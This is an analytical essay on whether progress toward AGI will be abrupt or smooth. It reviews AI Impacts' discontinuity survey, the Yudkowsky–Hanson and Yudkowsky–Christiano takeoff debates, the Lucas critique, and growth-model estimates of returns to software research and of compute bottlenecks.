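AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will involve a large discontinuity. The researchers found none convincing and saw no reason to put the chance of one above the "extremely low" base rate for all technologies, though they considered the question open.

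One argument for a jump is that a company with a single human-level AI can run a vast number of copies of it. The researchers answered that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because those computers already have a slightly worse player.

Another argument is that a small technical gain could cross a threshold and suddenly become very valuable. Suppose a gun that fires bullets at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one just under that speed. If today's guns reach only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will pay almost a hundred times more to build one that reaches 500. Bullet speed may then jump, but buyers get little more for their money, because the new gun costs so much. The researchers noted that the argument was theoretical, although nuclear weapons seem to fit it.

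The phrase "extremely low" is out of date, because the researchers had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years when they wrote it. After the full survey, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, but still not that common. The rest of the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, because an argument that fails to show that AI is an exception fails whether the rate is 1% or 20%.

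A more serious objection is that the survey mostly counted the wrong kind of break. In recursive self-improvement, each round can be only a little faster than the last, with no single enormous advance. AI Impacts accepts that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, even if it soon looked like one to us. The more relevant measure for this theory is how often growth rates rise sharply, which happened in about 15 of the 38 trends. Book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 years after the invention of printing. The airspeed record went from rising by 16 miles per hour a year to rising by 129 around the time of a 1956 British jet.

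In the same survey, large jumps look uncommon, but sudden changes in growth rate look fairly common, occurring in about 40% of trends. This figure comes from the same hand-picked sample, and Grace described it as a quick observation that needed checking. It is also weak evidence about self-improvement, because the faster growth typically came from a new kind of machine or material. Still, it means that a low base rate for discontinuities can't rule out an abrupt trajectory.

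In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one sharp change in the growth rate coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

In response to the self-improvement argument, AI Impacts argues that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and for long enough to dominate the world. That seems right as a starting point, but "feedback loops" is a much broader category than "technologies", and nobody has counted its members.

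### Choosing what to compare AI with

Using these figures for AI assumes that it is comparable to bridges, ships and explosives. Other comparisons suggest different outcomes. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, suggests decades of fast but steady progress. Hanson's economic transitions suggest a sharp rise in growth across the whole economy. The origin of humans suggests that one species, or perhaps one project, can pull far ahead of all the others. Failed prophecies of a transformed world suggest that little will change.

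Each comparison is based on something true about AI. AI runs on chips, it could do much of the economy's work, it is a form of intelligence, and people have made extravagant predictions about it for decades. A forecaster could average the four, but deciding how much weight to give each one raises the same problem as choosing between them.

A single precedent can support opposite conclusions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the history of such arguments and divide the people who make them into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. One early example is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology and thought in general. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His work could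 be cited either as an early observation of accelerating progress or as a failed prediction.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar use of Moore's Law. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but argues that a steeper curve always follows, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. On this basis he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. His theory is hard to test with the record of any one technology, because it predicts that every technology will eventually stall. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious. He said that such a future depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible, both of which he thought likely but not certain.

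Fisher and Severini distinguish two camps by whether they expect AI to transform society. They conclude that the camps disagree mainly about history and technological change, and much less about the technology itself. They also think that people who call the transformation inevitable have a great deal to prove. Whether AI will transform society is a separate question from whether it will do so abruptly. Kurzweil, for example, expects a complete transformation along a smooth curve.

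Their diagnosis applies better to the choice of reference class than to the individual cases. Anyone can check whether explosive power per kilogram jumped in 1945, but deciding whether AI will resemble explosives takes judgement, and machine learning experts have no special authority on that question.

Yudkowsky called this problem reference class tennis, and his solution was to reason about causes instead. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended this approach in a 2021 discussion. He argued that to predict what the first bomb able to destroy a city would do, we should calculate from physics and spend little or no time on the first steam engine or the first telescope.

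The best reply is that people have to choose their causal models too, and they choose different ones. Bensinger's example works because physicists shared a well-tested theory from which they could calculate how much energy fission releases. Nobody has such a theory of intelligence. When Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2021, both reasoned from causes and still disagreed. They accepted that an AI able to complete a takeoff in two years would exist before one that could do it in two hours. Christiano was confident that the slower one would come years earlier, and Yudkowsky was not.

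Someone who disagrees with a count of past cases can at least look for cases it left out. The count can also be a starting point for reasoning about causes. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took Sempere's upper figure of 24% and argued that it should be lower for AI, perhaps 5%. His reasons were that AI involves nothing like the new physics behind the atomic bomb, that people had already worked on it for sixty years, and that a jump close to human level is a narrower prediction than a jump at any point. Someone else could adjust the figure upwards for other reasons, and both would know where they disagreed.

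### Chess engines and AlphaGo

Christiano expected AI to develop much as computers, planes, trains and solar panels had. He considered nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible case and thought Yudkowsky was expecting something more extreme. Yudkowsky replied that one could surely draw a graph on which even nuclear weapons looked like ordinary progress, for instance by comparing destruction with the whole industry's spending. The figures for cost per ton of TNT come close to showing this.

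They had the same argument about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano measured progress in stones, the handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The first published version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of about four years earlier, and roughly one of those stones came from more computing power. On this measure, AlphaGo was close to the trend.

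Yudkowsky wondered whether somebody had chosen this measure in hindsight to make the progress look predictable, because going from strong amateur to top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He thought the obvious choice was Elo, a rating system based on game results. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, and that he was using one stone to mean a fixed difference in Elo anyway.

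He then did the calculation in Elo for AlphaGo's successor, which learned by playing against itself. It was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier trend of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, so the program was 11 years ahead of the trend. But at least two of those years came from better hardware, and programs that play against versions of themselves tend to get inflated ratings. Christiano first estimated five or six years, then seven to nine, and settled on about ten, which he agreed was a lot more than five.

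AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is ten years, so the 11-year figure counts as a moderate discontinuity and the figure adjusted for hardware doesn't, although both describe the same program. A third measure, whether any program can beat the world's best player, can only be no or yes, so it has to change abruptly however smoothly the ratings rise.

Chess shows the same contrast. On the Swedish rating list that AI Impacts used, no program between 1984 and 2018 was more than ten years ahead of trend, and the largest departure, in 2007, was a bit over five years. But most people remember 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. When Christiano asked what a graph of chess engines would look like, Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that it would bend upwards at Deep Blue and again when DeepMind's programs arrived.

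Christiano thought progress in Go had been less smooth because very few people had worked on Go programs, so a well-funded company that took an interest could find large improvements that nobody had made. He expected fewer such surprises in AI as a whole, because it was becoming a huge industry with many companies competing for every improvement. Yudkowsky had less faith in competition. He had been reading about the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande for weeks before the markets reacted, and if professional investors could be that late, he saw no reason to think that AI companies would find every improvement early.

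Chess and Go can't settle this, because a takeoff depends on how good AI systems are at improving AI. Christiano expected that ability to grow steadily, while Yudkowsky expected it to stay negligible and then rise suddenly. They had decades of game ratings, but no comparable record of AI systems doing AI research.

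## Extending a curve after its causes have changed

Human researchers produced nearly all the technological trends that people extend to forecast AI, from the ratings of chess programs to the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky's main objection to these forecasts is that AI would take over from the researchers. His argument runs as follows:

1. People whose brains work at a fixed speed produced the trend.
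2. Advanced AI would replace them with something that thinks at a different speed, and perhaps in a different way.
3. A trend need not continue after its cause has changed.
4. So the trend cannot, by itself, rule out a sharp break when AI takes over the research.

The conclusion removes a reason to expect a smooth trajectory without giving a reason to expect an abrupt one. If both hypotheses predict steady progress for as long as humans do the research, decades of steady progress have a likelihood ratio of one and favour neither. Someone who gave an abrupt takeoff a 5% chance only because past progress was steady would have to drop that reason, but they would need other evidence before moving to 50%.

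A new cause could even slow progress. Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) that optimizes its own code. It might make itself 50% faster, but only once, because the faster version would apply the same optimizations.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call the third premise the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. Yudkowsky used it to explain his disagreement with Hanson. Lucas's example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The curve seemed to imply that governments could get more people into work by accepting higher inflation.

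But the data came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped doing so in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. By the time Lucas wrote, inflation and unemployment were both high.

In a simplified example, workers expect prices to rise by 2% a year, so they agree to raises of 2%. If prices actually rise by 6%, labour becomes cheaper for employers, who hire more people. After a few years of this, workers ask for raises of 6%. Labour is no longer cheap, so the extra jobs disappear, but the inflation remains.

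Lucas concluded that economists should predict the effects of a new policy from things the policy would leave unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology. A curve that only summarizes what people did under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

The critique doesn't mean that every trend breaks when its causes change, and it doesn't predict the direction of the break. To know which way the Phillips curve would move, economists needed a theory of how people form expectations. Similarly, anyone who predicts that AI will speed up research needs a theory of what limits research now.

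### Moore's Law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to the version of Moore's Law in which computing speed doubles every 18 months. He once asked Kurzweil about a graph on which a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, then became a thousand times as powerful, and then a billion times, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky wondered why the trend wouldn't change once such powerful minds existed. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would be what kept Moore's Law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve just as fast as the machines got better at improving them.

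Yudkowsky warned against holding Kurzweil to an answer given on the spot, and offered a better argument for Kurzweil's position. Moore's Law has lasted through several kinds of hardware, whereas nobody has experience of superintelligence, so perhaps we should trust the trend more than our speculations. That record is good evidence that the trend can survive a change of hardware, but much weaker evidence that it would survive the replacement of human engineers, because the engineers were human throughout.

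Human engineers gain 18 months of experience in 18 calendar months, so we can't tell from the past record which of the two a doubling requires. Yudkowsky thought it was obviously the experience, since chips improve because people work on them, not because time passes.

To separate the two, he imagined engineers whose minds run as software on the chips they design. They start at ordinary human speed, so the first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. On the new chips they think twice as fast and do the next 18 months of work in nine. The doubling after that takes four and a half months.

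| Doublings completed | Months needed with human engineers | Months needed with engineers running on their own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 |
| 3 | 54 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 72 | 33.75 |
| 5 | 90 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 180 | 35.96 |

As in Chalmers's speed explosion, the total time never exceeds a fixed limit, here 36 months. That limit depends on the arbitrary assumption that the engineers wait for a full doubling before they move to new chips. If they gained from every small improvement immediately, the limit would be 26 months.

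Yudkowsky didn't believe these numbers. Progress might not follow this curve even before it reached physical limits. Building chips also requires experiments and factories, so he had to assume that robots and sensors sped up along with the engineers. He also assumed that customers and investors ran on the same chips. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and complained that it left out smarter minds, which he thought would matter more than faster ones.

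Yudkowsky still expected progress to speed up. Since the engineers would speed up along with the chips, chips could go on doubling every 18 calendar months only if each doubling took the engineers twice as much experience as the one before: 18 months, then three years, then six. The tenth would take them 768 years. The difficulty did not climb like this while humans did the work, so it would have to start climbing just as the engineers sped up. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. An ordinary obstacle would not prevent the speed-up either, because engineers running 64 times as fast as humans would get through ten years of being stuck in about eight weeks.

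However, each doubling was already getting harder to some extent. Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel had put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into successive generations of chips, while the doublings kept to schedule. If engineers thought a hundred times faster but new colleagues and factories still arrived at the old rate, progress might speed up by far less than a hundredfold.

Even so, the old trend would continue unchanged only if faster engineers didn't speed up progress at all. That could happen if something other than engineering set the pace. In a footnote, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected from Moore's Law. Such a company might use faster engineers to cut costs rather than to release new chips sooner.

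This explanation becomes harder to believe as the difference in speed grows. Signals travel along nerves at 100 metres per second at most, less than a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky argued that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than ours. At that speed, engineers would have one and a half million years of thought in eighteen months, and it is hard to imagine why they would need all of it to double the speed of a chip. The example is deliberately extreme, though, and gives no reason to think that the first AIs to do research will be anywhere near that fast.

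### "Test near, apply far"

We can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured how difficult each improvement was. Yudkowsky gave this objection to an imaginary critic, who asks how many other invisible curves might lie behind Moore's Law and what we would predict by extending them. Hanson stated a more general rule in "Test Near, Apply Far", a post that he and Yudkowsky reprinted. He argued that because new theories are very easy to invent, we should try them first on subjects where we have plenty of data. We have almost no data about the distant future, which makes it "just the wrong place to try new things".

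One of his examples was a new kind of matter that would explain the enormous voids in the distant universe. Before believing in it, we should ask where we could find or make some nearby. Another was prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Anyone who doubts them should start by testing them on topics that produce many forecasts in a short time, so that they can be compared with other methods on the same questions.

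Hanson thought the economics of growth had passed this kind of test. He said thousands of researchers had spent decades using its concepts to understand innovation, while Yudkowsky had devised his own concepts and few others had tried them.

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's ideas against the past. Yudkowsky had written that the human brain, like natural selection before it, usually stays the same while its products improve. Occasionally an invention such as sex or science changes the process of improvement itself, and then everything speeds up. Hanson took this to mean that the largest increases in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science.

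Hanson found that the kinds of change Yudkowsky had listed were a poor match for past speed-ups. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were of these kinds, and neither was of the most important kind. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause a future speed-up if changes of this sort hadn't caused the past ones.

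Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking about how quickly better designs appear, which population growth may not reflect. If the supply of prey is fixed, a new wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves than before. The example is sound, but if neither population nor output measures the kind of progress Yudkowsky meant, it is unclear what past observation would count against his theory.

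The Lucas critique also weakens Hanson's forecast less than it weakens an extension of Moore's Law. Hunting, farming and industry each changed how the economy grew, so his short list of growth modes is partly a record of what happens when causes change. He meant his forecast to cover whichever great innovation comes next, AI or not. Yudkowsky found this hard to accept because he saw no reason why a superintelligence should be limited to doubling the economy every month, though he could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would cut the doubling time to about seven years. In his view, the human brain had stayed much the same through farming and industry, so neither was evidence of what happens when intelligence itself changes.

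Hanson's rule also has a drawback. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before it appeared. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it decently. People who follow the rule will believe fewer bad theories, but they will sometimes fail to foresee an event that has no close precedent.

The two then argued about which theories count as tested. Hanson pointed out that simple growth models can already include computers that do research, and he had built one. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* added computers that could do human work to a standard model in which productivity rises with practice, and the resulting economy doubled in months.

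Yudkowsky objected that the paper modelled an increase in the number of workers but not in their speed. Hanson answered that simple models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. But a hundred people working for a year can't always do what one person does in a hundred years, because some work has to happen in sequence. With chips a hundred times as fast, a laboratory could run a hundred times as many researchers, the same number at a hundred times the speed, or some mixture. It would choose the most productive option, so Yudkowsky thought it would gain at least as much as it would from a hundredfold increase in speed.

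Yudkowsky also asked Hanson to apply his standard evenly. Hanson had added new assumptions to a familiar model and still regarded it as respectable. Yudkowsky asked whether a model with faster researchers would be just as good if it added no more assumptions than that, and how many new assumptions a model could have before it stopped counting as tested. Unless Hanson applied the standard evenly, it might exclude only models whose conclusions he disliked.

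Hanson replied that testing is a matter of degree and that there was no such line. He said we should trust a model more the better tested its parts are and the closer the new case is to the old ones. He agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately, and said that productivity could rise enormously even in a model built from well-tested ideas.

Hanson's standard is sensible, and it supports some parts of Yudkowsky's argument better than others. The 36-month sum deserves almost no confidence, because it extends one simple formula far beyond the conditions in which people have observed it. The claim that researchers who work faster get more done in a year is much safer, because we see this wherever people work at different speeds. But a speed-up need not be sudden, and the standard gives little support to the claim that this one would be.

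### Computers already help to design computers

The second premise, that AI would introduce a new cause, can also be challenged. During the 2008 debate, a commenter, Tim Tyler, repeatedly pointed out that chip engineers already use computers, so the feedback from better chips to better engineering is part of Moore's Law. The objection is strongest if each generation of chips was harder to design than the last and better computers helped make up the difference. The steady trend would then be the result of both effects, and computers might have to do more and more of the work just to keep it going.

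Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 that revealed nothing about how to build them. If the feedback from better computers to chip design were strong, the pace of progress should change dramatically. He guessed that each doubling would take 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones, instead of 18. The engineers would still think at the same speed, and he believed their thinking was closer to being the bottleneck. If the engineers' minds ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them think 64 times as fast.

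He said these were guesses and invited anyone at Intel to correct him. The figure for the old machines looks too low. With speeds doubling every 18 months, a computer from 1998 would be about a hundred times slower than one from 2008, so a simulation that once took a day would take more than three months. In 2013 Yudkowsky himself wrote that chips with two billion transistors were beyond human engineers without computer assistance.

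However, an input can be essential without limiting how fast the work goes. A hospital can't run without electricity, but doubling the supply wouldn't cure patients twice as fast. Likewise, engineers' dependence on computers doesn't show that better computers speed them up much. The half of the test with computers from the future matters more, and there Yudkowsky's guess is more plausible.

Yudkowsky argued that "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not." He illustrated the difference between weak and strong feedback with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays him another $500 a year. The man spends the payments, so his income rises once and then stays flat, whereas reinvesting them would keep it growing. Yudkowsky thought computers that help engineers resembled the single bond, while engineers running on computers resembled the reinvestment.

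Yudkowsky had distinguished tremendous effects from small ones without defining either, and Hanson saw no way to draw the line in a realistic model. Hanson added that factors can promote each other's growth in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that he was comparing two versions of a system, not sorting systems into two types. He thereby accepted that feedback comes in degrees. For example, an AI that writes and tests code for human researchers adds more feedback than a simulation program but less than a researcher who runs on a chip.

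If the old trend already includes a slowly growing contribution from computers, that contribution can keep growing at the same pace without breaking the trend. The trend would break only if the contribution grew faster than before or extended to work that had been holding everything else back.

Yudkowsky expected both to happen at about the same time. He thought progress would jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, because it could then improve the methods that produced it. He admitted this rested on an intuition he did not fully trust. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that programmers would gradually push an AI to average human ability before it could improve itself, and said this would count against his view to some degree.

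Hanson saw less reason to expect a jump. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after their 2011 debate, he extended his earlier point about small insights to AI, which he argued had advanced largely through cheaper hardware and the combination of many small contributions. He also observed that when the first humans, farmers and factories appeared, the number of people the world could support did not leap immediately but began to grow faster. That history is evidence against a jump in level, though a sharp rise in the growth rate would still be consistent with it.

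Progress can accelerate sharply even when AI takes over work from people gradually. Suppose a doubling requires 18 months of human work, and AI does some of that work a hundred times as fast while people do the rest at their usual speed. When AI does half the work, the doubling still takes about nine months, because people need that long for their half. At 90% it takes two months, at 99% about eleven days, and at 100% between five and six days. The last tenth of the handover therefore makes progress about eleven times as fast, whereas the first half doubles its speed. If that last tenth took twenty years, forecasters would have time to notice the acceleration and adjust, but if it took six months, progress would break sharply from the earlier trend, even though AI had been taking over the work for years.

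## Why several explanations fit the same growth record

How much AI will speed up research depends partly on what has driven progress so far. Yudkowsky used the example of engineers running on their own chips to contrast two possible causes of Moore's Law, the passing of time and the amount of thinking engineers do. He also named a third, investment in factories and research, which has grown faster than computing power.

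The past record can't separate these explanations, because spending and the amount of thinking researchers did both grew as the years passed. Suppose spending doubled every year while chips doubled in speed every two years. The same record would then fit both the claim that chip speed doubles every two years and the claim that each doubling takes four times as much spending as the last.

The explanations lead to different predictions if faster AI researchers attract more money. Progress would speed up if spending drives it, but its pace would not change if time does.

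Several explanations can fit the same data but disagree about new cases, a problem called underdetermination. Another fifty years of the same steady growth would not help us choose between them. Yudkowsky thought the problem was worse for the final products of many interacting parts than for regular things like atoms. The growth of an industry or an economy is such a product.

### Mathematics that the data never test

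Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about growth economics. In some well-known models, people create new ideas by combining old ones. A thousand ideas can form about 166 million groups of three, far more than anyone could explore, so in these models progress depends on the number of people exploring ideas, not the supply of ideas. If such a model fits the record, economists have tested that conclusion but not the formula behind it, because a model that combined ideas four at a time, which gives about 41 billion groups, would fit just as well.

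He thought economists should simply say they assume there are more ideas than people to exploit them. He doubted the assumption, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the notion of an unlimited supply of really good ideas.

An untested detail in a model matters only if the forecast depends on it. A model of this kind may describe well an economy that spends its usual share of income on research. But a forecast of what happens if AI makes research a thousand times cheaper depends on the detail, because people might then explore enough ideas to run short of new ones.

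A commenter told Yudkowsky to apply the same test to his own theories. Yudkowsky had argued that the evolution of human intelligence did not run into diminishing returns, because a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, has mostly the same architecture, and doesn't seem to have taken a thousand times as much evolution to produce. Hanson answered that the difference in size was far from enough to show this. He was right, because a comparison of two species also fits other explanations, such as a single large benefit from language that further increases in brain size would not repeat.

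Even a correct account of the past can be applied in more than one way. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer doing 10 trillion calculations a second could do the work of a human brain. Yudkowsky read this as a forecast that AI would arrive by about 2008. A commenter replied that Moravec's own date for human-level machines was 2028, and that nobody would gain much by running a ten-million-dollar machine in place of a person they could hire for less. The same estimate and growth curve gave dates about twenty years apart, depending on whether the forecaster looked for the first computer that was fast enough or the first that was also cheap.

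Another commenter suggested giving each model a probability and averaging their forecasts. That is a sensible way to make decisions, but when the models fit the record equally well, the probabilities come entirely from what the forecaster believed before looking at the record.

### A growth law with two unknowns

Economists can state the problem exactly, using a law that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. In the law, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant:

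growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress 29% more slowly each time the level of technology, A, doubles.

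Suppose research effort L grows at a steady rate n. Then L^λ grows at λn, which raises the growth rate of A, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A, which lowers it. The two effects balance, and growth is steady, when A grows at λn/β. If A grew faster than that, the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than L^λ, and growth would slow until it returned to λn/β.

We can therefore use a record of steady growth to calculate the ratio λ/β, but not either exponent separately. We get the ratio by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

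Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to A because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As technology advances, growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

For example, suppose research effort has grown by 20% a year and technology by 30%, so r is 1.5. The table shows two pairs of exponents that fit this record exactly. Its times are for continuous growth that starts at 30% a year when AI takes over.

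| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before automation | 30% a year | 30% a year |
| r | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Growth rate after automation is proportional to | A^0.2 | A^0.1 |
| Rise in A needed to double the growth rate | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Time needed to double the growth rate | 8 years | 17 years |

If the law holds, we can conclude from the record that growth will accelerate, but not how quickly. Many other pairs of λ and β also fit the record. For example, if λ is 0.06 and β is 0.04, r is still 1.5, but the growth rate takes 83 years to double.

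The models differ even more if automation also brings a sudden increase in research effort. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect that soon after AI can automate AI research, it will contribute orders of magnitude more thinking to that research than people do. If effort rose a thousandfold overnight, growth would become 63 times as fast with a λ of 0.6 but only eight times as fast with a λ of 0.3. Technology that had doubled every 2.3 years would then double every two weeks in the first model and every three and a half months in the second. Both changes would be abrupt, but a government would have far less time to respond to the faster one.

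The exponents λ and β would be easier to tell apart if research effort had sometimes changed suddenly. If the number of researchers had once doubled overnight, growth would have risen by 52% with a λ of 0.6 and by 23% with a λ of 0.3. But in most fields effort and technology have risen together. In the American data that Erdil and colleagues examined, the correlation between the two was 0.974. They calculated that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling λ from β.

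### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. Erdil and colleagues report that the paper's central estimate for the whole American economy was an r of about 0.32, assuming λ is 1. This means that research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once. American productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a similar r of about 0.27.

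Erdil and colleagues fitted the data themselves and found an r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out a λ of zero. If λ is zero, research effort, as Bloom and his co-authors measured it, has no effect on productivity. This brings back the possibility that progress depends only on the passing of time. Few people believe that about productivity, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside this record.

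An r of 0.3 wouldn't prevent a large speed-up if research effort grew fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same law to a decade of very rapid growth in AI research effort. Productivity ends up about 50 times higher, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. The form of the law is also open to choice. The paper tries another in which ideas never get harder to find but growth depends only on the logarithm of research effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate.

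Estimates for software, which matter more for AI, are higher. The table compares Erdil and colleagues' software results with their figure for the American economy.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| American productivity | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if λ is above zero |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
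| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Under the model, each range in the last four rows has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. All four estimates rest on very little data. For each field, the researchers had only one figure for the average speed of progress, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the most detailed study of returns to software research so far, and repeats its conclusion that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but the evidence doesn't settle the question.

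The estimate of r can change depending on whose effort is counted. For a chess program, the count could include only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group starts from almost nothing and grows much faster. If software improved by 60% a year while the narrow group grew by 60% and the wide group by 20%, r would be 1 using the narrow group and 3 using the wide group.

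Stockfish has by far the best data of the software fields. Its developers publish frequent measurements of its strength and of the number of tests they run each day. Because the amount of testing went up and down, Erdil and colleagues could estimate the exponents separately, at about 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, and their fit gives an r of 0.83. Dividing the growth rates, 55% a year for efficiency and 23% for testing, gives an r of 2.4. For the same program, the fit implies that automated research would slow down, while the shortcut implies that it would accelerate. The fit deserves more trust because the shortcut assumes steady growth, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when the program began to judge positions with a small neural network.

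Forethought explains what r means for AI with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two such researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the next one takes three months and the one after that takes four and a half. If each needs only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

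For AI software as it develops today, Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between about 1 and 4. They start with estimates like the one for computer vision and raise them, because those estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. They think accounting for each of these might double r. These adjustments are judgements, and without them most of the estimates would be much closer to 1.

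They then lower the range for r to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers. Past software improvements came while computing power was growing fast, and researchers may have needed that growth to find them. An r estimated from that period may therefore not hold when computing power is fixed, which is an instance of the Lucas critique.

Values in that range lead to very different futures. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after automation takes 30 days. With an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so software improves about eightfold in seven months and then very slowly. With an r of 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite improvement after 102 days, although physical limits would stop the growth before then. Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. With an r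 of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

The speed in these examples depends on λ as well as r. If r is 2 but λ is 0.5, the formula reaches infinity in about 190 days instead of 102. Forethought's graph of progress after automation leaves out the losses from researchers duplicating each other's work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If those losses are large, an explosion would unfold more slowly than the graph suggests, even if the estimate of r is right.

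### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI research needs both people to design experiments and computers to run them. If the number of AI researchers multiplied while the computers stayed the same, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another as their prices change. More thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, computing power sets a limit that more thinking cannot overcome.

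Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the condition for runaway growth. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is still enough. If σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

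One study estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measured how much more computing power a company used per employee when computing became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need not just computing power but experiments close to the size of the latest models, which keep getting bigger. When they measured the number of such experiments instead of computing power, the same 27 observations gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. This version of the analysis almost rules out an intelligence explosion, whereas the first version left room for one.

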